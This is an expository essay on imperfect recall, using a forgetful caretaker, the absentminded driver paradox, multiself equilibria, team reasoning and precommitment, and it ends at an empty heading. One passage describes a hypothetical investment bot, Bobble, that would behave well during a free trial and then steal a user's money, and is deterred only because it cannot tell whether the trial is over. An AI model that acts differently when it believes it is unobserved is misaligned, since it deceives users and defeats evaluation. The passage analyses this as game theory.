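# How an agent whose memory is repeatedly erased can coordinate with its past and future selves

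## What does an agent lose when its memory is erased, and what survives?

Some agents have to act over long periods without a continuous memory, such as people with severe amnesia or software agents that start every session with no memory of earlier ones. Such an agent may still have goals that take weeks to achieve, and it can pursue them only through a series of selves that do not remember one another. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s as imperfect recall. Philosophers encounter it when they study memory and intention, and computer scientists encounter it whenever a machine restarts from stored data that somebody may have altered.

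A hypothetical caretaker lives alone in a large old house and looks after its pipes, its boiler and a locked storeroom. Every night she loses all memory of her days in the house, and every morning she finds a notebook on the kitchen table. She understands her condition. Monday's caretaker and Tuesday's caretaker are one person, but for planning they count as two time-slices. A time-slice, or self, is the agent during one stretch between two erasures. An erasure removes what an earlier self knew and puts nothing in its place.

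### What goes and what stays

The caretaker forgets what she observed, such as which pipe was leaking. She also forgets what she did, why she did it, and how many days she has spent in the house. She can sometimes recover some of this information without the rest. If she wakes to a freshly painted door and wet brushes, she can infer that she painted the door, but not why. If there is a calendar on the wall, she may know that this is her fortieth day without knowing what happened on the earlier days.

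The caretaker still has her goals and her habits of reasoning. The habits are useful because on Tuesday she can often work out what she did on Monday by asking what she would have done. The painted door, the neighbours who saw her paint it, and the notebook also survive. The notebook is the clearest example of a record, which is anything outside the erased memory that carries information to a later self.

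How much damage an erasure does therefore depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its memory. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, argue that game theory should describe what the rules of a situation reveal to a player separately from what the player retains. They use chess as one illustration. In a friendly game over a table, the players see the pieces and the latest move but no list of earlier moves. An online platform also shows them a complete log. In blind chess, they learn only the last move and have to work out the position themselves. Suppose a player in each of these games forgets everything between turns. The online player loses almost nothing. The friendly player loses the history but still has the board, which is usually enough to find a good move. The blind player can't work out the position from the last move alone.

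### Information sets and the kinds of forgetting

Game theorists represent this kind of situation as a tree. Each branching point is either a choice by the agent or a chance event, and each path ends in a payoff. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it chooses. The agent knows which information set it has reached but not which point in the set, so any plan must prescribe the same action at every point in it.

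Harold Kuhn introduced perfect recall in 1953, describing a player who can "remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) formalizes the idea. Let exp(h), the agent's experience at a decision point h, be the ordered list of information sets it has passed through and actions it has taken on the way to h, ending with the information set that contains h. The agent has perfect recall if exp(h) = exp(h′) for any two points h and h′ in the same information set. If two points in one set have different experiences, the agent has imperfect recall, because it has lost information that would have told them apart.

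The simplest loss is that of an observation, which *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) calls signal loss. Suppose that on Monday the caretaker discovers a leak, in the left or right pipe with equal probability. She can call a plumber at once, for a payoff of 2, or wait until Tuesday and close one valve. If the left pipe is leaking, closing the left valve has a payoff of 3 and closing the right valve has a payoff of −6. If the right pipe is leaking, closing the right valve has a payoff of 4 and closing the left valve has a payoff of −2. By Tuesday she will have forgotten which pipe is leaking, so her two possible positions form a single information set, and she must close the same valve in both.

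With her memory intact, she would always wait and average 3.5. Without it, her best plan is to call the plumber if the left pipe leaks, wait if the right pipe leaks, and close the right valve on any Tuesday when she finds a leak. This plan averages 3. The loss is small because, under this plan, a leak that is still there on Tuesday must be in the right pipe, so she knows which valve to close without remembering which pipe leaked.

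That inference requires Tuesday's caretaker to know the plan. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2016) point out that most work in game theory assumes this knowledge, which they call "a nontrivial assumption". The tree and payoffs above come from their "match nature" game. An erasure may remove the plan too. In that example the loss does little harm, since the caretaker can recompute the best plan from the payoffs. But if the two pipes were exactly alike, with 3 for the correct valve and −6 for the wrong one, there would be two equally good plans, one for each valve, and Tuesday's caretaker couldn't tell which one Monday's caretaker was following. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might then take the safe option in both cases. The caretaker would get 2, whereas a remembered plan would have given her 2.5.

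An agent can also forget its own action. On Monday the caretaker hides the spare key under the mat or in the shed, and on Tuesday she has time to search only one of them. She gets 2 if she chooses the shed both days, 1 if she chooses the mat both days, and nothing if her choices differ. Her Tuesday information set contains two points that differ only in where she hid the key. She need not lose anything by forgetting. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, prove that a lone agent following its best plan does as well without recall as with it, provided that the problem contains no chance events and the agent never loses track of whether it has already faced the present decision. Without chance events, a fixed plan determines everything that will happen, so an agent that knows the plan has nothing else to remember.

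The proviso about losing track concerns absentmindedness, a form of imperfect recall in which the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced the present decision. In the tree, a single path runs through the same information set more than once. For example, suppose a caretaker must open a water tank's inlet one morning and close it the next, and any other sequence ruins the pump. If she cannot tell the two mornings apart, no fixed rule works, because "always open" fails on the second morning and "always close" fails on the first. Her best option is to toss a coin each day, which succeeds one time in four. Berker and colleagues generalize this with a player called Lenny, whose memory resets every round and who must play one action for the first half of n rounds and another for the second half. Lenny would be certain to succeed with recall, but without it the best achievable chance is 1/2ⁿ,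 or one in sixteen for four rounds.

Hillas and Kvasov recount in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall* that Kuhn's definition of a game excluded such cases. J. R. Isbell admitted them in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein later named them "absentmindedness" and gave the best-known example, a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next. Isbell also showed that randomising can help a lone agent only if it is absentminded. Otherwise, some fixed rule always does at least as well.

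Which record is worth keeping depends on what the agent would otherwise forget. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that an agent that knows how many moves have passed cannot be absentminded. A reliable wall calendar would therefore solve Lenny's problem. It would not help Dory, another of Berker and colleagues' players, who sees one of n equally likely signals and has to reproduce it twice, the second time after forgetting it. In the caretaker's house, the signal might be an alarm code, drawn at random from ten thousand, which she must enter on Monday and again on Tuesday. Even if she knows it is Tuesday, her chance of entering the right code that day is one in ten thousand unless she has a record of the code.

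These results concern an agent on its own. If it follows its best plan, remembering more can never make it worse off, since it can ignore what it remembers. This no longer holds when other people are involved. Berker and colleagues give the case of Alice, who is deciding whether to use an investment bot called Bobble that comes with a free trial. If Bobble has perfect recall, it does best by behaving well during the trial and then stealing her money. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, cheating is too risky, because it might be exposed during the trial, when there is nothing to steal. Bobble therefore cooperates throughout, Alice invests, and both do better. So erasing an agent's memory can make it more trustworthy to outsiders, at least when they know about the erasure.

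In all of these trees the agent is ignorant but not deceived, because its information set, the positions it still considers possible, always includes the true one. Rewriting differs from erasure in that it replaces true memories or records with false ones. Battigalli and Generoso represent memory as a rule that assigns to each actual sequence of experiences the set of sequences the agent afterwards considers possible. Forgetting makes this set larger. If an agent has seen 0, then 0, then 1, and remembers only the last item and the number of items, four sequences remain possible. If it still remembers the last item but knows only that there were at most three items, seven remain. What they call information distortion makes the set exclude the actual sequence. Information sets cannot represent this, because every decision point belongs by definition to its own information set. The standard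 theory of imperfect recall therefore covers erasure but not rewriting, and its results do not automatically carry over to an agent whose memories or notes may be false.

### The forgetful agent as an organisation

Imperfect recall need not be psychological. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that a driver with a perfect mental picture of every junction may still fail to recognise the seventeenth exit, because they cannot work out which junction they are at. They also report an older reading, due to Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation rather than one forgetful person. Its many members share the same interests and act on different occasions, but either they cannot pass on what they know or the organisation has to keep their instructions simple. Each member receives an instruction for the occasion on which they will act, and game theorists call the whole collection of instructions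 a strategy.

Carminati and colleagues support Isbell's reading with a proof that, for contests between two sides with opposed interests, games between forgetful players and games between teams are equivalent. To turn a forgetful player into a team, one assigns each information set to a different person and gives them all a share of the same payoff. To go the other way, one merges the team members into a single coordinator, who forgets on one member's turn whatever only another member had seen. The members may talk freely before play begins but not during it. Bridge partners are in roughly this situation, and Gimbert and colleagues study bridge bidding by treating each partnership as one player with imperfect recall.

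An example adapted from Carminati and colleagues shows how much talking beforehand can help. On Monday the caretaker learns which of two cupboards holds the silver, and she can leave a single mark in the notebook, which a burglar will also read. On Tuesday she and the burglar each pick a cupboard, and she succeeds only if she is right and the burglar is wrong. If her two selves share nothing that the burglar lacks, she can expect to succeed one time in four. But suppose she tossed a coin beforehand, and both selves know the result but the burglar doesn't. Monday's caretaker marks the right cupboard on heads and the wrong one on tails, and Tuesday's caretaker reads the mark accordingly. The burglar learns nothing from the mark, and her chance of success rises to one in two. A real team can easily arrange such a coin toss, but it helps the caretaker only if the result survives the erasure somewhere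 the burglar cannot look.

A team may also fail to act as a single agent. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* distinguishes agents who occupy a player's information sets and act cooperatively from those who act independently. In the hidden key example, if Monday's caretaker expects Tuesday's to look under the mat, she does best to put the key there, and if Tuesday's expects to find it there, she does best to look there. Neither has any reason to change her own choice, although both would prefer the shed, so shared interests do not guarantee that separate selves will find the better arrangement.

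Isbell's picture also fits much present-day software, whose designers decide what it will remember. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions a driving assistant that takes control after a serious human error and has to judge how good the driver is, although privacy rules forbid it to store anything about that driver. The paper also mentions programs that run as many copies for many users, with no copy having access to what the others have seen.

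### What the notebook adds

The caretaker has a notebook, but Piccione and Rubinstein assume that their decision maker may not use any "external device" to keep track of information it would otherwise lose. They therefore set aside the question of how much memory is worth the resources it takes. A notebook that was complete, effortless to keep and beyond doubt would restore perfect recall. Real notebooks are incomplete, take effort to keep and can be doubted, so somebody has to decide what to write down and the reader has to decide what to believe. An entry is also a move in the game, made by a self who may have purposes of her own or by someone else entirely.

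Problems between time-slices can therefore have three sources, which need different remedies. In the leaking-pipe example, the selves want the same thing and differ only in what they know, so fuller notes help, as does a plan that both can reconstruct.

Notes are much less useful when the selves want different things. For example, Monday's caretaker may want to keep the wine in the storeroom for a guest, while Friday's would like to drink it. Economists had a framework for such conflicts before they studied absentmindedness. In 1956 Robert Strotz proposed treating a person whose plans conflict over time as a collection of selves, none of whom controls the others. The standard example is Ulysses, who was tied to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens, and his conflict involved no memory loss. Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish changed tastes from imperfect recall, and in their problems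 the agent's preferences stay constant. In practice an erasure may cause both, since a caretaker who no longer remembers last winter's fire may also no longer care much about the stove.

Finally, the selves may agree about everything but communicate through a corrupted record. Pages go missing, a stranger adds a line, or an earlier self writes something untrue. *Social Memory Evidence and Conflict* gives some reason to doubt that physical traces will expose such errors. It models a conflict between two countries in which each generation learns about the past from its predecessors' private messages and from imperfect physical evidence. If people care enough about the future, all-out war can occur arbitrarily often in equilibrium, however precise the physical evidence is. This cannot happen in the standard repeated game, where the same players remember everything. A country's generations are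 different people rather than one person at different times, and the two countries are rivals, but the result suggests that good evidence about the past does not by itself make up for unreliable testimony.

The caretaker may be unable to tell which of these troubles she has. Suppose she opens the notebook on Tuesday and finds, in what looks like her own handwriting, an instruction not to enter the storeroom. She should obey if Monday's self had smelled gas in there, but if Monday's self was only protecting the wine, she might reasonably decide for herself whether to go in. If a burglar wrote the instruction, she should check the storeroom first.

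## Can a plan made before the erasure be carried out after it?

Suppose the caretaker's notebook is reliable and she wants the same things every day. On Sunday she works out the best plan for the week and writes it on the first page. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a well-known result that, with perfect recall, a plan is optimal at the outset if and only if it is time-consistent, meaning that it still looks best at every point where the agent must carry it out. With imperfect recall, a later self may want to abandon the best plan, and a plan that no self wants to change may be a poor one.

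### The absentminded driver

The standard example is a driver sitting in a bar late at night, planning his way home. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this when he makes his plan.

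He cannot plan to exit only at the second intersection. "Always exit" yields 0 and "always continue" yields 1, so he does better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection, with a fresh draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3. He should therefore exit with probability 1/3, and the trip is worth 4/3.

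Now he reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Let a be the probability he gives to its being the first one. If he continues with probability p from here on, he expects

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

because at the second intersection exiting yields 4 and continuing yields 1. The best choice is p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or zero if that is negative, and it equals 2/3 only if a = 1. But he has no right to be certain that he is at the first intersection. Over three trips under his plan, he reaches the first intersection three times and the second twice on average, so a should be 3/5. The formula then recommends p = 1/3. By his own estimate, switching to this rule raises his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. Yet if he switches at the first intersection and keeps to the new rule, the whole trip is worth only 1, no more than if he had planned never to exit.

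His tastes have not changed, and he always knew that he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because two plausible principles conflict: that he should keep a plan when he has learned nothing unexpected, and that he should maximise his expected payoff given what he now believes.

The only time-consistent rule, meaning one he would never want to revise, is to exit with probability 5/9. If he continues with probability p, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability p, so a = 1/(1 + p). Putting this into the formula gives p = 2/3 − p/2, and hence p = 4/9. The rule's expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he could have had and the 5/4 he would get by tossing a fair coin.

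### What can a self control?

When the driver reconsidered, he chose a value of p for this intersection and any later one. Suppose instead that he controls only his current choice and takes as given that his other self will follow the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the modified multiself approach. It turns the problem into a multiself game, in which his self at each time is a separate player.

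Under the best plan, the driver is at the first intersection with probability 3/5. If he exits, he expects (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first intersection, his next self will exit with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5 as well. Since the two actions are equally good, he has no reason to depart from the planned odds. If he expected his other self to continue more often than two times in three, he would prefer to exit, and if less often, he would prefer to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes this test, in any problem with a single agent. (A remark after their proposition gives 2/3 as the driver's probability of exiting, which is a slip for continuing.)

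The plan is worth 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 on the road because the first figure is an average over trips and the second is an average over intersections. A trip that gets past the first exit has an average payoff of 2 and contains two intersections, while a trip that ends at the first exit has a payoff of 0 and contains one. Averaging over intersections therefore gives the better trips double weight.

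Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver faces different considerations when planning than on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. They argue that he controls only his action at the intersection where he is. He also knows, of the two intersections, that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other". His selves can coordinate only before he sets out. On this view, the calculation that favoured p = 1/3 was mistaken because it assumed he could also control his action at the other intersection.

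Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his view, the driver does evaluate his plan differently on the road because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change. As Milano and Perea (2023) explain the argument in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, the driver realises that he may already be at the second intersection, where it is too late to carry out the whole plan. Rabinowicz holds that this gives the driver no real reason to abandon the plan.

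Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied to the first round of critics. Most of the critics recommended exiting with probability 1/3, but they disagreed about why. Gilboa, for example, replaced the driver with two independent agents, either of whom might have to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that this game has a second equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other continues, with an average payoff of 2 that no rule can give the driver. Aumann, Hart and Perry had complained that the driver could control what he does at the next intersection only through a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process could persuade him that his change of mind is a single event, when he will face identical circumstances later.

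They also imagine giving the driver a program that calculates the rational odds at each intersection. Before it acts, he can type Y to accept its output, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program recommends the best plan and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, he should sometimes type N. For instance, a replacement with p = 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. The 5/9 rule is the only one that never gives him a reason to type N. Piccione and Rubinstein say they are "still confused" about the resolution, and they doubt that decision theory can identify one correct analysis.

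For an agent that really loses its memory, part of this dispute is factual. Typing N changes what later selves will do, and so does replacing a plan in a notebook. A driver without such a device cannot do this, because he forgets his new intention before he reaches the next intersection. Aumann, Hart and Perry describe his position correctly, at least about cause and effect.

The same question arises without absentmindedness. Under the best plan in the leaking-pipe example, the caretaker calls a plumber if the left pipe leaks. But if she finds it leaking on Monday, she would rather wait and have the left valve closed on Tuesday, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If Tuesday's caretaker knows only the old plan, however, she will close the right valve, for a payoff of −6. Battigalli, another critic, therefore lets a self revise only its present action and its actions at points that the original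 plan would never have reached. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it may be possible to pass on an order even when it is impossible to pass on the information behind it. An officer who can see the battlefield may be able to tell the artillery whether to fire even if he cannot describe the enemy's position to them. Similarly, the caretaker may forget everything about the leak but find the word "left" in her notebook, which is enough for her to carry out the better plan.

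### Betting against the driver

Milano and Perea think the driver should change his mind, and that doing so is rational. They divide the evening into two periods and consider three possible trips, ending at the motel, at home or in the dangerous area. This gives six combinations of trip and period. When the driver sees an intersection, he can rule out the one in which he took the first exit and it is now the second period. He has therefore learned something, contrary to what most earlier writers assumed.

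If he conditions on this evidence and treats his choice as the one he makes at every intersection, he should maximise (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which gives p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. This differs from the time-consistent 4/9 because his belief about where he is varies here with the rule he is considering, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein held it fixed. When he plans in the bar, the best value is still 2/3.

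Milano and Perea support this way of updating with a Dutch strategy, a series of bets at different times, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss. If the driver continues at each intersection with probability 2/3, his odds of avoiding the dangerous area are 2 to 1 in the bar. Their method raises these odds to 4 to 1 on the road. A driver who thinks reaching an intersection tells him nothing new keeps his odds at 2 to 1. In the bar, a bookmaker offers him a bet that pays 2 if he avoids the dangerous area and costs him 3.5 if he does not. At each intersection, the bookmaker offers another bet that costs him 1.25 if he avoids the area and pays 3 if he does not. At his odds, each bet has an expected value of 1/6, so he accepts. He loses 0.5 either way, because he takes the second bet twice if he avoids the area and once if he does not. Milano and Perea prove that he is safe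 from every scheme of this form if and only if his odds double when he reaches an intersection.

The theorem is correct, but it supports less than they conclude from it. It tells the driver how to adjust his odds for any given rate of continuing, including 2/3, so it does not show that keeping to the original plan exposes him to a loss. He also reasons inconsistently, treating his choice of route as common to both intersections but judging a bet as a single event. If he judged bets as he judges routes, the doubled odds would themselves make him exploitable. Suppose that at each intersection the bookmaker offers him a bet that wins 1 if he avoids the dangerous area and loses 6 if he does not. At odds of 4 to 1, and expecting to accept at both intersections, he values this at (4/5) × 2 − (1/5) × 6 = 0.4. In the bar he would also accept a bet that costs him 2.5 if he avoids the area and pays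 5.5 if he does not. Together, these bets lose him 0.5 wherever he ends up.

Tewolde and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on complexity, describe two consistent ways to combine beliefs with choices. In one, the driver weights each possible trip by the number of intersections it contains and treats his other self's choice as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. In the other, he gives each trip its original probability and treats his choice as common to every point in the information set, as evidential decision theory recommends. The original plan is acceptable under both. The value of 0.53 comes from weighting trips by their intersections while also treating the choice as common. Which weighting is right is a separate dispute, familiar from the Sleeping Beauty problem, but a driver who uses either consistent method can keep the plan he made in the bar.

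Milano and Perea are more pessimistic about commitment. They conclude that it is not rational for the driver to bind himself to either 2/3 or 0.53, because he will regret 2/3 on the road, and 0.53 is a bad choice by the standards he has in the bar. But they allow that if he has to fix a rule in the bar and cannot change it, he should choose 2/3, and they compare him to a passenger.

They also give a version of the story with no conflict, in which being absentminded at an exit means failing to notice it and driving past. If the driver plans to leave the road, he gets home only if he misses the first exit and notices the second. When he sees an exit, he learns only that he has not missed both. If he had missed both, he would have reached the motel under any plan, so this information cannot change which plan is better. But in the original story, the driver sees every exit and loses track of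 how many he has seen.

### What do people do at the intersection?

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, tested whether people change their plans as the paradox predicts. They had 144 students in Jena choose routes on maps like the driver's, with varying payoffs. In the planning stage, each student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it, with replacement, at each intersection, so students could choose odds instead of a single action. In the second stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and the student filled an urn each time without a reminder of the earlier choice. In ten of the payoff patterns, the second exit had the highest payoff, as in the driver's problem.

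The students seem to have understood the task. On maps where one action was always best, more than 90% of planning choices were exactly right, and across the ten paradoxical patterns, the correlation between average choices and the optimal odds was 0.91. The students also seem to have lost track of which maps they had seen. When the experimenters asked one group to bet on whether a map was appearing for the first or second time, its members chose the safest bet 85% of the time. Another group, which effectively had a 50% chance of being right either way, chose it 81% of the time.

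In all ten patterns and all four versions of the experiment, the students were less likely to continue in the second stage than they had planned. The difference was statistically significant in 37 of the 40 comparisons. In one pattern, the payoffs were 0, 40 and 10, ten times the driver's payoffs. For this pattern, the average chance of continuing fell from a planned 78.0% to 44.4% in the second stage of one version, and from 76.6% to 53.4% in another. The optimal plan is to continue with a 66.7% chance. The 44.4% matches the time-consistent rule of 4/9, but this is weak evidence that the students had worked out the rule, because their original plans were well above the optimum.

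Timing is a simpler explanation for part of the drop. In two of the versions, the first appearance of a map always counted as the first intersection, so a student could sensibly exit more often as the session went on. The average chance of continuing fell to 69.0% of its planned level in these versions. In the other two, the computer decided at random which appearance counted as which intersection, so timing gave no clue, and the average fell only to 85.1%.

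Even in those versions, students who guessed that they were at the second intersection exited more often than students who guessed the first, although their guesses carried no information. They treated a guess as knowledge, whereas the driver in the paradox weighs both possibilities. The experiment therefore shows clearly that people depart from their plans in this situation, as Levati and colleagues conclude, but less clearly why. A forgetful agent's later self may do worse if it tries to guess where it is in the plan than if it uses the planned odds.

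### Stuck with the worse plan

If each self can change only its own choice, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan, but an agent may also have no reason to abandon a bad plan. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. Suppose, for illustration, that the payoff is 3 for (R, r), 1 for (L, l) and 0 for any mismatch. As with the caretaker's hidden key, the agent can settle on the worse pair, (L, l), because neither self can gain by changing only its own choice.

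This trap disappears if the first self can revise the whole plan, because that self would replace (L, l) with (R, r) at once. (L, l) is therefore stable in the multiself game but not time-consistent. The ability to revise its successors' instructions lets an agent escape a bad plan like this one, but also exposes it to the driver's temptation.

The trap also depends on how sure the selves are of each other's choices. If the first self gives probability x to r, then R is worth 3x and L is worth 1 − x, so R is better whenever x is above 1/4. A modest doubt that the successor will choose l would be enough to break the pattern. But selves who follow (L, l) predict each other correctly, so they have no evidence to raise that doubt.

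*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the modified multiself approach to games with several players and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. One of its examples shows that this result guarantees little. An absentminded driver is fleeing from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits. She is always caught if she takes the second exit, which has a camera. If she continues with probability p at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

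In the multiself equilibrium, p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45, and she escapes 38% of the time. Against the same policeman, she would escape 55% of the time by always exiting and 45% of the time by always continuing. Her equilibrium rule is the worst she could choose against him, yet no self can improve her chances by changing only its own action. Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach fits best when a player can control only her immediate action, and is less relevant when she has more say over her future.

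### Reaching the better plan

The simplest remedy is to fix a rule in advance. In the bar, the driver decides to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, and on the road he follows that rule without choosing again. Despite their doubts about the paradox, Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The rule needs little enforcement when the selves share the same goals, because a self that knows the rule and expects the others to follow it cannot do better by changing only its own action, as the calculation with 8/5 showed. In the L and R example, the rule only has to direct both selves to (R, r).

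If the erasure removes the rule, the driver can work it out again, and so can the selves in the L and R example, because each problem has a single best plan. When several plans are equally good, as with the two identical pipes, the agent needs either a record of its choice or a tie-breaking convention that survives the erasure along with its habits. To follow the planned odds on the road, the driver also needs a coin, a die or the ability to make random choices unaided.

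A second remedy, team reasoning, requires no earlier agreement. Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, starts from a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players face the same problem as the selves in the L and R example, with "high" better than "low". Standard game theory can't recommend high, because each player should match whatever the other does, and the theory does not determine what that will be. A team reasoner instead treats the group as the one acting. It asks which combination of actions would be best for the group, and then does its own part. Caring more about the other player would not have the same effect, since the players' interests already coincide.

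Gold applies this to a person's time-slices. Each self asks what the person over time should do, rather than what it alone should do. If both selves in the L and R example reason this way, and each is confident that the other does, they choose R and r.

Gold's main example shows what happens when that confidence is incomplete. Jo has an exam and passes only if she studies on both of the two preceding days. Each day of study reduces her utility by 3, and passing adds 10. For the person as a whole, studying twice yields 4, studying once yields −3 and never studying yields 0. Suppose the first self reasons as part of the team and assigns probability p to the second doing the same. It should study if 4p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 3/7. A self that doubts its successor may therefore be right not to study, even when it is considering the whole person's interests.

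Team reasoning suits a forgetful agent because it requires no memory of what earlier selves did or agreed. But each self still has to see itself as part of the team and expect the others to do the same. Gold only sketches how this happens, suggesting that selves may recognise that they share long-term interests or notice that they are similar or connected. Gold cites psychological experiments in which people became more patient when researchers made them feel more connected to their future selves. An erasure could plausibly weaken that feeling. An agent that knows its goals and methods survive intact has a better basis for trust, because it can predict its successor's reasoning from its own.

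A shared identity may make the prediction unnecessary. A caretaker who thinks of herself as someone who always checks the boiler can act on that description without working out what Thursday's caretaker will expect of Friday's. If every self accepts the same description, they can all converge on it as a default.

But an identity can also support a bad pattern. Suppose that each day the caretaker can do a full round of the house, worth 3, a short round, worth 1, or nothing, and that she records her choice in the notebook. Every self counts tomorrow's payoff at nine-tenths of today's, the next day's at nine-tenths of that, and so on. Each self believes that its successors will do short rounds as long as the notebook shows only short rounds, and that they will do nothing ever again if it shows anything else. A short round is then worth 10 in total, counting the short rounds that follow, while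 a full round is worth only 3 because nothing follows it. So every self does the short round and correctly predicts that the next will too. If they trusted one another to do full rounds, the total would be 30.

The threat behind this pattern is not credible. After a full round, the next self would have no reason to do nothing, since another full round would bring it 3 even if it expected all its successors to give up. No self discovers this, because none tests it. The pattern also depends on the notebook, because without it no self could react to what earlier selves had done, and each would do the full round. A complete record can therefore sustain a kind of distrust that erasure alone would prevent. A stable identity can also be the wrong one to preserve, as when a caretaker thinks of herself as unreliable.

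### How hard is it to find the best plan?

The driver's best plan can be found with a line of algebra, but larger problems can be very hard. An agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to its actions. If the agent has perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

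Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that, with imperfect recall, even deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. This holds for a decision tree only three moves deep with a single information set. It also holds without absentmindedness, for trees four moves deep with two actions at each information set. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that the problem remains hard even in an approximate version, where the agent only has to distinguish a reachable target from one that every plan misses by some fixed margin below 1/8.

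An agent can find its best plan in polynomial time if it forgets only its own past actions, a pattern researchers call A-loss recall. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this result to a larger class of problems. It also proves that any problem without absentmindedness can be converted into one with A-loss recall. But unless P = NP, the conversion cannot always be done in polynomial time, because then the hard cases could be solved in polynomial time too.

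Stable plans are usually easier to find than the best plan. In the multiself game, where each self treats the others' choices as fixed, the equilibria are the plans for which, to a first approximation, no small change in the odds at any one information set raises the expected payoff. Standard methods can approach such a plan by repeatedly adjusting the odds to improve the payoff. Finding one to very high precision is CLS-complete, and computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for doing so. CLS is a class of problems that covers this sort of gradual local search. If each self instead assumes it makes the same choice at every point in its information set, as evidential decision theory recommends, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard.

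Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared methods on 61 problems, including tests of AI agents in simulation and decisions under privacy rules. A commercial program that guarantees the best plan finished only on tiny cases. Methods that look only for a stable plan handled much larger ones. The fastest were regret matching methods, which give more weight to actions that would have done better so far. They were often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods, and their plans were at least as good.

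These results affect what the caretaker should write down before an erasure. Her later selves may share her goals and intelligence but lack the time to repeat a long search, so the plan itself can be more useful to them than a full description of the problem. Given the plan and the payoffs, a later self can quickly check whether changing any single choice would improve it. But (L, l) would pass that check even though a better plan exists, and in general she has no quick way to confirm that no better plan exists.

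## How does precommitment work on a self that will not remember it?

The driver's selves all wanted to get home, so once they had a good plan they had no reason to depart from it. An agent whose later selves want something different may need to precommit, which means acting now to remove options a later self will have, or to change their payoffs. Ulysses had himself tied to his mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. He expected to beg for release, so he told his crew, who had wax in their ears, to tighten the ropes if he did. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which brought the problem of conflicting later selves into economics, has his order as its epigraph.

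Strotz asked whether a person who plans his spending will keep to the plan when everything turns out as he expected. In general he will only if he discounts the future at a constant rate, so that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. If he gives extra weight to whatever is close, he will keep revising his plans as the dates approach. Once he notices this, he can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, even though taking it in nine would have earned him interest. A person who does not precommit can instead choose the best plan that his later selves will follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

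Economists now usually use a simpler version of this pattern, called present bias. A self with present bias counts today's payoffs in full and multiplies all later payoffs by the same factor below 1. The factor cancels out when it compares two later days, so it plans to be patient tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the new self counts that day's payoffs in full and applies the factor to all later ones, so it is impatient too.

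The economist Thomas Schelling described people with such conflicts as behaving as if two selves took turns in command. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), a traveller asks for a room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film. Schelling thinks the two selves can hardly bargain, because they are never present together. The traveller still knows in the evening why his room has no television, but a caretaker who loses her memory overnight will not remember why she restricted herself. Whether that matters depends on the precommitment device she used.

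### What each device needs from the later self

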